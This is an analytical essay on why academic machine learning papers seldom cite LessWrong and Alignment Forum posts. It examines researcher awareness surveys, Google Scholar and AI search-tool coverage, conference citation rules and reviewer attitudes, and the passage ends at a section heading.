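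These numbers give a rough upper limit on how many people can have read the related posts. Someone who had read and remembered a forum post about instrumental convergence would know at least a little about the concept, so no more than about 37% of this sample can have done so. The numbers don't give a minimum, because people can learn these concepts elsewhere. A researcher could know scalable oversight well without ever opening LessWrong, for example, since it was one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 arXiv paper. Most forum posts are also much less famous than these concepts, so fewer people will have read them.

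Researchers can also hold an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Even if everyone who knew the term "instrumental convergence" agreed, about 14% of respondents accepted something close to the idea but knew the term barely or not at all. If one of them wrote a paper about it, they might leave out the earlier posts unintentionally.

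Awareness of alignment may have grown since Gates's study. In 2022, fewer than half of Gates's interviewees had heard of alignment, whereas about two-thirds of Field's respondents knew at least a little about it. ChatGPT came out between the two studies. But the questions differed, Field's sample included some safety researchers, and only about one in ten people replied. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. If so, unfamiliarity was more common among the people emailed than the table shows.

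Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. It could equally be that sceptics don't bother to read it.

Neither study reported whether researchers knew of LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, so the only evidence is anecdotal. One LessWrong user wrote that their partner had attended a major machine learning conference where nobody mentioned the site. A commenter thought the researchers there knew the older alignment work and considered it a dead end. The original account was second-hand, and researchers could have left the site unmentioned either because they didn't know of it or because they dismissed the work.

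The surveys also sampled machine learning researchers in general. Researchers whose paper closely resembles a forum post work on the post's subject, so they are more likely to have colleagues who read the forums. Field's percentages therefore probably exaggerate how often ignorance of a post explains a missing citation, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Maps of publication and collaboration

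If alignment research is mostly on the forums, someone who reads only papers will miss much of it. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment writing that included 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. Someone who read all the papers and none of the posts would have seen about a quarter of these texts and a smaller share of the theoretical ones. These counts don't measure how many ideas that reader would have missed, because a post may be a short comment or an early version of a paper. The study shows where people published, but not who read or cited their work.

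The closest large study of ties between researchers measured a different divide, the one between AI safety and AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorships stayed within safety or within ethics. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

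This is weak evidence about forum posts. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, and they chose co-authorship over citations partly because citations are a noisy sign of intellectual influence. People also often read and cite researchers they have never written with. The study shows that researchers with overlapping interests can publish at the same group of conferences yet rarely work together. If contact between the forums and academia depends on a similarly small number of people, an author's chance of hearing about a post may depend on whether one of those people is a colleague. Testing that would require a network that includes forum posts and the papers that cite them.

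### Which authors could still be unaware?

In interpretability, it has become much harder to believe that researchers haven't heard of the community at all. Mechanistic researchers began publishing at academic conferences in 2023, and many NLP researchers adopted the word "mechanistic" for their own work. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as before. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, co-written by Saphra, says previously scattered communities have "increasingly converged" under the term. Its overview of methods gives unreviewed work its own colour, so its authors were plainly willing to cite such work, though that category includes more than forum posts.

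Researchers can know the community without reading the forum, though. An academic can now follow mechanistic interpretability entirely through conference papers, which was barely possible in 2022. That makes indirect credit more likely. According to *Mechanist* (2026), interpretability research is still spread across preprints, conference papers and blogs, often with different terms for closely related mechanisms, which makes it harder to search.

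Authors who work at AI safety nonprofits, or on the safety and interpretability teams of frontier laboratories, are the most likely to know about the forums. These researchers work closely together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), for example, has authors from the nonprofits Apollo Research, FAR AI and METR, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from universities including Harvard, MIT and Northeastern. Another author was at MATS, a training programme that since 2021 has been a major way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. It would be surprising if any of them had not heard of the Alignment Forum. Others at frontier laboratories may not have, since a specialist in image generation, for example, may have no contact with the safety team.

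University groups without such ties could more easily be unaware of the posts, but an author's university is poor evidence of whether the author has such ties. Three of the researchers on that list were at MIT, and so were the four who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. That doesn't show that the four read the forums or talked to anyone who did. Past co-authors, acknowledgements and time in a programme such as MATS are better evidence because they identify particular people who might have passed on a post.

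Even people who know the Alignment Forum can miss a relevant post. In 2022, developers of software for alignment researchers surveyed 22 people, and about half said they communicated their research mainly on the forum. Yet one participant reported not reading most of what appears there and following only a few people they knew. Another wanted a tool to find out whether someone had already had the same idea under a different name. These are only two people in a small sample.

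Suppose, for illustration, that every researcher at a safety nonprofit reads the Alignment Forum, that one in ten university researchers does, and that each reader has seen a fifth of its posts. Then 20% of the nonprofit researchers and 2% of the university researchers would know a given post, so most researchers in both groups would not know it. Researchers should be considerably more likely to know a post on their own topic, especially if it was widely discussed. Ignorance is therefore a weak explanation when a safety researcher omits a prominent post on their own speciality, but a reasonable one when the post was obscure.

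Authors can also know about the forums and decide not to read them. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), an academic review, describes LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as "central platforms" for discussing AI safety within certain communities, but leaves them out because it covers only peer-reviewed research. It lists this among its limitations. Its authors may never have seen many of the posts that anticipated the papers they reviewed. But they knew where to find such posts, so if they missed any, it was at least partly because they chose to cover only peer-reviewed work.

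## Could an author who looked find the right post?

An author who knows about the forums and is willing to cite them may still not find the relevant post. Suppose a researcher trains a chatbot to get high scores from an automatic grader, and notices that after a while the answers get worse even though the scores keep rising. Before writing this up, the researcher looks for earlier work in databases of academic papers, then in the references of those papers, and perhaps on the open web. The search services' own rules and descriptions show fairly well whether a forum post could turn up at each stage, but not how often one does.

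### Databases of papers

The obvious place to start is Google Scholar, whose *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require a website to consist primarily of scholarly articles. These include preprints and technical reports but not news, magazine articles or editorials. Each article also needs its own address, and Google's software must be able to identify its title, author and date. A forum post can easily meet the requirements for individual articles, but LessWrong has trouble meeting the one for websites. Its tag index lists 20,017 posts under "AI", but also 5,966 under "Rationality" and 4,742 under "Practical", and includes tags for addiction and aesthetics.

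Google seems to apply the rule loosely. In 2022, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a similar site with thousands of posts, noticed that Google Scholar had begun to list a few of them. A search restricted to the site returned about 48, some with the wrong titles, according to the discussion under *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*. One user thought Google had found them because academics had cited them. Another, who worked in search optimisation, thought the software had recognised scholarly writing on its own.

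If the first user was right, authors can find a post in Google Scholar only after other authors have cited it. Google Scholar does sometimes list a work only because papers cite it. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traced one reference that appeared there only as a record of other papers' citations, with no underlying document.

Website owners can make their pages more likely to appear in Google Scholar by adding hidden labels for the title, author and date. The essayist gwern reported in the comments on *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* that a small set of these labels was enough to get gwern.net listed. A developer of the Effective Altruism Forum had code for such labels ready in 2022. A small software change like this could make many posts visible at once, so a search that failed a few years ago might succeed today.

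Semantic Scholar, a free database run by the Allen Institute for AI, is less promising. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) lists more than 50 sources for it, including publishers, arXiv and a web crawler. Much of the processing starts with software extracting the text and references from a PDF. *About Semantic Scholar* still describes the collection as academic papers from publishers, data providers and web crawls. Neither description mentions forums, but the design suggests that a forum post would normally be missing, because it is a web page with no PDF and no publisher.

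Authors also rely on these databases when they write the reference list. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers, mostly computer scientists, and found that 72.6% took their reference details mainly from Google Scholar's "Cite" button. Citing a forum post therefore takes these researchers out of their usual routine, though the figure doesn't show where they had found the papers they cited. Yalvacer, in *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, asked for a similar button on LessWrong and guessed that its absence partly explains why policy reports ignore research posted there.

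### Following references

The researcher can next work backwards through the reference lists of relevant papers. A forum post will appear there if one of those papers cited it, but the researcher may have to open the PDF to see it. Kinney and colleagues build Semantic Scholar's citation network by matching each reference with a paper in the collection. A reference to a post usually has no match, so someone who clicks from paper to paper in the database won't see it.

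Working forwards means starting from a known text and listing everything that later cited it. This helps even less, because a database can't list the papers that cite a post unless the post has its own record. Starting from a famous paper instead will turn up later papers but not the forum threads that discussed it, since those threads aren't in the database either.

Both methods work only if somebody has already made the connection, and even Wentworth and Lorell did not make it for Wentworth's own posts. But once a widely read paper cites a post, anyone who reads the paper's bibliography can find it.

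### The open web and the forums themselves

An ordinary web search isn't limited to scholarly articles, so it can find the posts, which are public pages. One LessWrong commenter said that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are the top results for AI safety topics. That is plausible for someone who searches with the forums' own terms, but less so for a researcher who types "reward model" and "quality drops".

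Forum users disagree about whether researchers rely on academic databases. One claimed that almost nobody uses them and even researchers mostly use normal Google. An academic replied that they use Google for the basics of a subject, but for serious research in an established field they use Google Scholar and then follow citations from there. A third commenter had prepared evidence summaries for industry and government, and had almost always excluded anything that Google Scholar and the publication repositories did not index. These are first-hand statements from three people, and formal evidence summaries tend to have stricter rules than the related-work section of a machine learning paper.

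A researcher who goes straight to LessWrong can use its search box or its tags. The tags are useful to anyone who knows the right one. At a minute per post, it takes about two hours to skim the 123 posts tagged "Abstraction" or the 102 tagged "Activation Engineering", but more than 330 hours to skim everything under "AI". Some tags, such as "Adversarial Training", are standard machine learning terms, while others, such as "Affective Death Spiral", mean little to an outsider.

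An author who finds the right tag may still miss the idea, because forum writers often develop an argument over a series of posts. A search engine matches a query against each page separately, so a query that combines the premise of the second post with the conclusion of the seventh may match neither. Google Scholar can't treat sections of one work as a single item if they are in separate files. Ideas that first appear in comments are even harder to find, since a comment has no title and may be under a post about something else.

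A researcher who searches for a colleague's name won't find posts that the colleague wrote under a username. In the thread that Yalvacer started, one participant called usernames in the author field awkward and hard to fix, and another suggested telling users that they were more likely to be cited if they used their real names.

Authors can also edit their posts at any time, but Google Scholar usually takes six to nine months to update an article it already lists, and may take years on very large sites. A post that closely resembles a paper today may do so only because of edits made after the paper appeared, so anyone who alleges a missing citation should check an archived copy of the post.

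### Translating a forum term

The researcher with the declining chatbot has run into Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, so academics know it too. In a December 2017 LessWrong post, Scott Garrabrant distinguished and named four ways it happens. The academic terms below are approximate equivalents of his names.

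| Garrabrant's term | What goes wrong | Words an academic might search for |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional Goodhart | Choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors | Regression to the mean, winner's curse, optimizer's curse |
| Extremal Goodhart | The link between score and goal breaks down at extreme scores | Distribution shift, reward overoptimization |
| Causal Goodhart | Raising the score does nothing for the goal, because the score never caused it | Confounding, spurious correlation |
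| Adversarial Goodhart | Other people learn to game the score | Strategic classification, manipulation |

To translate the first term, one starts by dropping the label and writing down the mechanism:

score = true quality + error

Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Then an answer that scores four points above average is, on average, only two points better than average, and the other two points are luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and decision analysts have studied a version of it as the optimizer's curse. A useful query would combine one of those phrases with "reward model", but it might well miss Garrabrant's post because it would contain neither "regressional" nor "Goodhart".

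This case is fairly easy because both sides at least use the word "Goodhart". A post is harder to find when its author invented the central term. But carefully translating a post's terms into academic ones can also weaken the case for citing it. Garrabrant's post added a classification, but regression to the mean, one part of it, is more than a century older than LessWrong, so a researcher who needs only that part may find an earlier academic source to cite.

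### What AI assistants search

Software that searches by meaning can do some of this translation. Of the 86 people who answered Xu and colleagues' question about AI tools, 75 used them for research, though many used them to polish text. Whether a search tool can find a forum post depends mainly on which sources it searches.

Several specialised assistants search only academic collections. Elicit covers about 138 million papers from Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and PubMed, including preprints, and excludes "non-academic publications". *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2026) describes how Asta, the Allen Institute's assistant, sends both a keyword and a meaning-based query to Semantic Scholar. According to *Eliot* (2026), Google's Scholar Labs breaks a question into topics and searches Google Scholar for them.

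General-purpose "deep research" tools, which run many searches and then write a report, cover a wider range of sources. *Deep Research Agents* (2025), a survey of such tools, describes Gemini Deep Research as using both Google Search and arXiv. The survey also covers AI Scientist, which generates research ideas and checks Semantic Scholar to see whether they are new. An idea that exists only on a forum would probably be judged new.

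| Tool | What it searches | Could it return a forum post? |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, PubMed | No |
| Asta | Semantic Scholar | Only if Semantic Scholar held it |
| Scholar Labs | Google Scholar | Only the few that Google Scholar lists |
| AI Scientist | Semantic Scholar | Only if Semantic Scholar held it |
| Gemini Deep Research | Google Search, arXiv | Yes |

The general-purpose tools use informal sources as well as papers. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) reports that Google's and OpenAI's tools tended to include links to sites such as Reddit and Facebook when they wrote surveys of language research. In another comparison, *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), Gemini used five to ten blogs, tutorials and similar pages in each run. Neither comparison counted LessWrong posts.

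A post that appears in the results may still go uncited. In the survey-writing test, both tools relied mostly on survey papers and summaries instead of the original sources, which would encourage indirect credit. Results also change from one run to the next. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa gave Asta the same ten questions twice, four days apart. For one question, only 13 of the 38 works in the first report appeared in the second, while for another question, 21 of 22 did. So a single search that finds no relevant post is poor evidence that none exists.

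Language models also tend to suggest papers that are already heavily cited. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, removed the references from 166 machine learning papers and asked models to suggest replacements from memory. Among GPT-4's suggestions that were real papers, the median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. A model with this bias would be unlikely to suggest a forum post with a handful of academic citations, although the study tested older models without access to search.

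AI models still concentrate their citations on some papers when citation counts are hidden. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models random sets of 30 papers, with real titles and abstracts but invented authors and no citation counts, and let them cite up to ten. Across 120 papers, the most cited tenth received between 23% and 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% if the models had chosen at random. Models from different companies largely favoured the same papers, while eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference. All the candidates were papers on a single topic, so the result doesn't show how models treat forum posts, but it does suggest that asking a second assistant may not correct the first one's choices.

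With these tools, we can fairly expect more of authors. OpenAI released its deep research tool in February 2025, nine months after Huh and colleagues published the Platonic representation hypothesis. An author in 2026 can describe an idea to an assistant with web access and ask who had it first, without knowing any forum vocabulary. By Kochen's standard of reasonable effort, "I couldn't find it" is therefore a weaker excuse than it was in 2024. It's still a fair excuse for authors who used an assistant that searches only papers and didn't realise how much it leaves out.

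### Turning a post into a preprint

If posts go uncited because authors can't find them, moving a post to arXiv should raise its citations. Google Scholar is more likely to regularly crawl sites such as preprint servers, according to *Academic Profiles*, a university library guide from LTU.

The best-known example is Garrabrant's post on Goodhart's law. David Manheim, who had discussed the subject with Garrabrant and written about it elsewhere, pushed to turn the post into a paper, and they put it on arXiv in 2018. Manheim reported on LessWrong that the paper received 7 citations in its first year and about 50 after that.

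This is only suggestive, because the paper was more than an easier-to-find copy of the post. Manheim estimated that the two of them and others spent about a hundred hours extending the argument to cover points of disagreement, drawing diagrams and polishing the text. So the paper was probably better than the post, and it looked more respectable to an author worried about reviewers. Manheim didn't say how often papers had cited the post, so there is nothing to compare the 57 citations with. Manheim also mentioned two other conversions from the previous year, but Google had not yet recorded any citations for them.

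Converting a post into a paper can also be difficult. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum had posted an analysis of grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly learns the general rule. Nanda printed the post to PDF and submitted it to arXiv, whose moderators rejected it because they don't accept the content type "Blog post". Commenters blamed the formatting, since one arXiv moderator apparently thought well of the content. Nanda then submitted a version typeset in LaTeX, as most machine learning papers are, and arXiv rejected that too, without an explanation. In January 2023, Nanda and colleagues got the work onto arXiv as a substantially reworked paper.

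Other authors found that the main burden was the labour. One had spent perhaps 20 hours writing a post and logged 89 hours turning it into a paper. Manheim, who helped, thought that the extra text, figures and citations improved it, but that the more scholarly style and the struggle with LaTeX margins added nothing. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv said that submitting one took less than 15 minutes, but those were already written as papers.

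Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who publishes widely in machine learning, thought most posts shouldn't be moved to arXiv. His rule of thumb was that a post that took less than about 300 hours of work probably doesn't belong there, because moderators reject work below a certain standard and the community shouldn't annoy them. The Goodhart paper doesn't fit this rule neatly, because Manheim estimated that the original post took well under 300 hours of specific work, though much more thought had gone into the subject beforehand.

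arXiv's rules add further hurdles. People submitting for the first time may need an endorsement from an established author, although in 2022 an academic email address was often enough. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. A forum post that argues for a view without new experiments or theorems would probably count as a position paper. Its author can no longer use arXiv to make it findable without peer review, while authors of experimental posts still can.

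Authors can also get a post into Google Scholar with less work. Google Scholar advises individual authors to put a PDF on their own website, with the title in large type, the authors' names below it and a section headed "References" at the end. Its software should normally find the file within several weeks. This would also test findability better than the Goodhart paper did, because if an author posted the unchanged text this way and citations rose, neither better content nor arXiv's reputation could explain the increase.

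## Do publishing rules and habits excuse the omission?

An author may find the right post but not cite it because it wasn't peer-reviewed. The author may think that citing unreviewed work isn't allowed, that it isn't required, or that it makes a paper look worse. Conference rules largely settle whether authors may or must cite a post. Whether a citation hurts a paper depends on how reviewers behave, and there is little evidence on that, most of it old.

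### What the conferences ask for

NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), three large conferences that cover machine learning as a whole, do not forbid authors to cite unreviewed work. Neither does the ACL, which sets the rules for the main conferences on language. The closest any of them comes to a ban is the line "only relevant publications can be cited" in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*. In the same sentence, ICML asks authors to keep self-citation to a minimum, so it probably meant to discourage padded reference lists.

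Lack of space is a poor excuse too. NeurIPS and ICLR limit the main text of a submission to nine pages but don't count the reference list, so an author can credit a post with about one clause of the main text.

The conferences differ more on what authors have to cite.

| Conference | Unreviewed work the authors did not know | Relevant work they knew | Work that influenced them | Simultaneous work |
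|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | May be excused | "Strongly encouraged" to cite it, if unreviewed | Should credit it | Published within two months of the deadline: no comparison required |
| NeurIPS | No special excuse | Expected to cite it, even if simultaneous | Must cite and discuss it | Online after 1 March 2026: cannot cause rejection |
| ICML | No special excuse, but reviewers may treat the gap as minor | Should cite it if it affects how original or significant the paper looks | Must cite it if the influence was significant | Public for less than two months at the deadline: discussion optional |
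| ACL | May be excused, especially if the work is recent or rarely cited | Should cite it | Must credit it | Less than three months old at the deadline: no detailed comparison required |

ICLR is the most lenient. Under its 2026 reviewer guide, arXiv is not a peer-reviewed venue, and authors need not compare their work with papers available only there. Reviewers may mention such papers but can't reject a submission for omitting the comparison. But NeurIPS treats arXiv papers exactly like published ones. It also gives extra scrutiny to submissions that closely resemble simultaneous work, to catch plagiarism and missing credit.

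ICML leaves more to reviewers' judgement. It tells them that citing all related work is difficult and often unnecessary, and that they should ask whether the missing work would change the paper's conclusions.

The ACL says authors should cite every relevant earlier work, whenever and however it first appeared, but excuses them for not knowing all unpublished work. Under the rules of ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the ACL's conferences, a missing reference counts as a problem only if the work is highly relevant and was published at least three months before the deadline. Posting to arXiv doesn't count as publication. Otherwise the reviewer should list the reference as a suggestion.

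These citation rules refer to papers, publications and preprints, but not to forum posts. If ICLR and the ACL excuse authors for missing a preprint, they would presumably excuse them for missing a post, which is harder to find. It is less clear that NeurIPS would treat a post like an arXiv paper.

### An author who knew the post

An author who used a source can't plead ignorance as an excuse for not citing it. NeurIPS, ICML and the ACL all require authors to cite work that influenced them, and ICLR's code of ethics asks researchers to "credit the creators of ideas". The most explicit rule is in *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024), which the ACL last approved in September 2025. It defines plagiarism as using someone else's earlier ideas, processes, results or words without acknowledging the person and the source. The rule applies whether or not the work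 was formally published, and the policy's examples include online preprints, tutorials, manuals and essays. Most forum posts are essays, so the rule fairly clearly covers them.

In its guidance on blogs, the University of Cambridge lists several reasons why a blog may be an unsuitable source and advises its researchers to judge each blog carefully. But it also tells them that a blog's informality "does not remove the obligation" to acknowledge ideas taken from it. If the blogger has also published the idea in a stable, peer-reviewed form, researchers may be able to use that version instead. The university recognises that some blogs contain original research that exists nowhere else, and in those cases there is no other version to cite.

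Under most of these rules, the strictest duty to cite doesn't apply to an author who had the idea first and read the post afterwards, because the post had no influence on the work. The ACL would still want the citation in principle, while ICLR would only encourage it.

Suppose, for example, that ICML's 2026 rules had applied to "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which it accepted in 2024 under that year's rules. Wentworth's posts were years old, so they would not have counted as simultaneous work. If they had significantly influenced Huh and colleagues, ICML would have required a citation, assuming that a post counts as a publication. If they hadn't, a reviewer would have asked whether citing them changed the conclusions. Citing them would not have changed the measurements, so the reviewer could reasonably have called the omission minor.

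Influence is also getting harder to trace. Cahill and colleagues ask authors who take a new idea from a language model to search for earlier work and cite it, as they would with any new idea. A model trained on web pages may have learned the idea from a forum post, so an author could use the post's idea without having seen the post. This is an inference about how such models work, not a documented case.

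Reviewers can see that a reference is missing, but not whether the authors had read the post. ICLR's procedure can partly solve this problem. For the 2027 conference, anyone with an account on the reviewing site could comment publicly on a submission under their own name between 29 October and 11 November 2026. Authors could revise their papers during the same two weeks, and software marked the changes. Someone who wrote a forum post could therefore point it out, and the authors could no longer say they didn't know about it. The comments and versions stay public, so a researcher could test whether ignorance explains the omissions by counting how often authors cite a post after such a comment when they hadn't before.

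### Does citing a post hurt a paper?

None of the four conferences tells reviewers to mark a paper down for citing unreviewed work, but some reviewers have reported doing so. Foster, Hearst and colleagues (2017), in *Report on ACL Survey on Preprint Publishing and Reviewing*, describe the ACL's June 2017 survey of 623 people, about a fifth of its membership. In free-text comments, some reviewers reported penalising papers that cite preprints extensively, though Foster and colleagues don't say how many.

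Of the 472 survey respondents who had reviewed for the ACL, 14% penalised a paper for failing to cite a very relevant preprint that they knew about, and around 40% commented on the gap without changing their recommendation. Slightly more, 20%, penalised a paper for not comparing its work with a preprint's experiments. That criticism wouldn't apply to a post that only argues for an idea, because the post has no experiments to compare with.

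So authors risked little by leaving a preprint out. If three reviewers know of the preprint and each independently has a 14% chance of penalising the omission, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.86³, or about 36%. Forum posts are less well known, and if each reviewer had only a 10% chance of knowing the post (an invented figure), the chance of a penalty would fall to about 4%. An author who worried even slightly about reviewers who dislike unreviewed sources would then do better to leave the post out.

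While 86% of respondents read preprints at least sometimes, only 54% cited them that often. Among the 282 who tended not to cite preprints, 93% said one reason was that they preferred to cite a published version when one existed. That preference is more likely to lead to indirect credit than to no credit. Others distrusted preprints because nobody had reviewed them. People who posted preprints themselves were far more likely to cite them often (47%, against 11% of those who seldom or never posted any), so familiarity with the format may matter as much as principles about peer review.

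These figures are more than nine years old and concern preprints. They predate the ACL's current approach to citation, which it adopted for deadlines from 2018 onwards. Reviewers have probably grown more relaxed about arXiv since then, but not necessarily about forums.

ICLR's current guide gives an example of a good review that leans towards rejection. The reviewer complains that the paper relies on an unpublished workshop paper to show that a problem exists, although ICLR had rejected the conference version and its reviewers had found serious flaws. "That is not work to build upon," the reviewer concludes. The complaint is about using a weak source as evidence. An author who writes that a similar idea appeared earlier in a forum post isn't using the post as evidence, so should be much less likely to draw this criticism.

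### The forum post that papers do cite

In 2020 a LessWrong user called nostalgebraist described a technique for looking inside language models, the *logit lens*. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer it holds a list of numbers for every position in the text. After the last layer it rescales this list and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every word or word fragment that could come next. The logit lens applies that last step early:

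scores at layer k = output matrix × rescaled list after layer k

The result is what the model would predict if it stopped at layer k. For example, with the prompt "The capital of France is", a researcher could look for the first layer where "Paris" gets the highest score.

Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the post under its author's username, next to two later academic papers, and describe its technique, the logit lens, as widely used in mechanistic interpretability. They then report the criticism that it gives a largely incomplete causal explanation. They also cite web pages by researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. So academics can include a pseudonymous forum post in an ordinary reference list, and they need only two sentences to credit it and report doubts about its method. But Saphra and Wiegreffe were writing a history of the field, which gave them more reason than most authors to name original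 sources.

The logit lens has several advantages that most posts lack. It has a distinctive name, and a research community adopted it. Anyone who can download a model can try it within minutes, because it reuses parts the model already has and needs no training. Its author used a pseudonym, so academic reputation can't have been essential.

How papers use the technique may matter most. A researcher who runs the logit lens has to name it so that readers know what was computed, and the name leads back to the post, whereas one who believes that different minds converge on the same concepts can simply say so. Huh and colleagues followed the same pattern when they cited Meta's blog post for a model. This suggests that authors cite unreviewed pages mainly when they use something from them, and much less when the pages merely contain the same idea, though two papers can't establish that. A fair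 test would compare how often papers cite posts that introduce a tool with how often they cite similarly read posts that only make an argument.

### Blog posts with peer review

ICLR has made blog posts more respectable by reviewing them. In *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*, Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues proposed a conference track for posts in which reviewers and authors would be anonymous to each other. They thought the conference's approval would help the format gain wider recognition. The proposal was narrow, since each post had to discuss a paper already published at ICLR, and people could not write about their own work or their institution's.

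The track has run every year since 2022 and has broadened. For 2026, ICLR invited posts that review past work, offer new interpretations of existing techniques, discuss problems such as reproducibility, analyse effects on society, or describe ideas the author tried without success. It let authors present accepted posts as posters at the main conference.

So at least one leading conference doesn't object to the format itself. But the track does little for the posts at issue here. The list includes ideas that failed and new views of old ideas, but has no obvious place for a new method that works. A post like the logit lens one might get in as a new interpretation of how models make predictions, while a theory of abstraction in all minds would be harder to fit. Authors also have to use the conference's template and submit anonymously, so a popular LessWrong post gains nothing from the track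 unless somebody reworks it.

The organisers say that blog posts are "not as recognized as standard scientific publications", and that few researchers therefore manage to keep an active blog and get noticed for it. They add that many of those who do are already well established or belong to large companies. Since the organisers run a venue for blog posts, this is first-hand testimony that the format carries less prestige, whatever the rules allow.

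### A literature review that left the forums out

The preference for peer-reviewed work is easiest to see when researchers write it into their method, as Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh did in *AI Safety for Everyone*, which covers mainly peer-reviewed research. They searched two academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with terms for stages in a system's life such as design or deployment. The search, completed on 1 November 2023, produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by starting from 11 influential papers and working outwards to related ones. After screening, 383 papers remained.

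Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh gave quality and rigour as the advantage of concentrating on peer-reviewed research, but they didn't apply that standard evenly. They added 117 papers partly to include influential preprints from arXiv, and made no such effort for influential forum posts. The reason may be practical, since preprints turn up in the references of other papers and most posts don't. They also wrote that a truly comprehensive analysis would ideally examine what is on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

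The review's largest group of papers deals with noisy data and outliers, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research addresses many practical problems in current systems. That conclusion is sound for peer-reviewed papers. But Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical alignment work tends to appear on the forum, so leaving out the forums probably makes the field look more applied than it is.

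Later authors may leave out forum posts because the review did. Someone who used the 383 papers as a reading list would find no forum posts in it, and someone who cited the review as background would have little reason to look for any. The review's table of representative work wouldn't help either, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose its entries by citation count, and few posts would have qualified even if they had been eligible. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh include a warning about the forums in the review, but an author who cites it needn't repeat the warning. How often this has happened is unknown, and finding out would mean checking the papers that cite the review for posts they should have cited.

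### When caution is reasonable

The University of Cambridge advises care with blogs because they usually lack peer review, it may be impossible to verify their authorship or contents, their text can change without warning, and the page can disappear. It notes that newspaper articles, technical reports and industry research often have similar problems. Machine learning papers regularly cite technical reports.

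The lack of peer review matters a great deal when a paper uses a post as evidence, but much less when it credits the post with an idea. Readers have good reason to object if a paper claims that models plan ahead and supports this only with an unreviewed experiment. But a post can be the first to present an idea even if its experiment was badly done, which is why Saphra and Wiegreffe's treatment of the logit lens works.

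Changing text is a more serious problem for credit, since an edit made after a paper appears can make a post resemble it. An access date at least lets readers know which version the author saw, so they can look for an archived copy. Uncertain authorship is easier to deal with, since Cambridge accepts a screen name in a reference. A citation to "nostalgebraist, 2020" credits the writer without needing a real name and leads readers to the right page.

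## Do authors avoid association with the rationalist and effective altruist communities?

An author who would cite a Meta blog post may still not want a LessWrong link in the reference list. LessWrong's community has unusual beliefs about AI and its own way of arguing, and some academics find the community irritating, embarrassing or worse. Several have said so in public, but they mostly discuss where they post and what they read, and rarely what they cite.

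### Four ways to keep a distance

Researchers can avoid the forums by not posting there, not reading the posts, or using the vocabulary of machine learning instead of the forums' own. Evidence that they do any of these things doesn't show that they leave out posts they have used, which would be more serious.

| What the author does | Effect on citations | First-hand evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't post on the forums | None directly | Several researchers say they do this |
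| Doesn't read the posts | The author misses relevant ones | Researchers mostly report it of others |
| Avoids forum vocabulary | Readers are less likely to notice the link to a post | Complaints about jargon, but no stated motive |
| Leaves out a post they used | A missing citation that breaks most conferences' rules | No known admission |

Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher, said he had never taken part in LessWrong because he thought its standards and its founding assumptions about AI were wrong. But he had been reading it for over a decade, so he may know more of its posts than most machine learning researchers do.

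Rohin Shah, then at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), posted on the Alignment Forum although he disagreed with much of its audience. He limited his participation because few people there shared his assumptions and private discussion was faster, not because of reputation. He estimated that he and another researcher had reached an understanding about five times faster in private messages than they would have in public comments. Shah also said that some machine learning researchers who care about safety deliberately ignore the forum's dominant viewpoint because they don't find it productive, which means they will miss relevant posts.

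An author's vocabulary is even weaker evidence of motive. Conference reviewers may not know the forums' terms, so even an author who admires the forums has good reason to use standard ones instead.

### The reception of one idea

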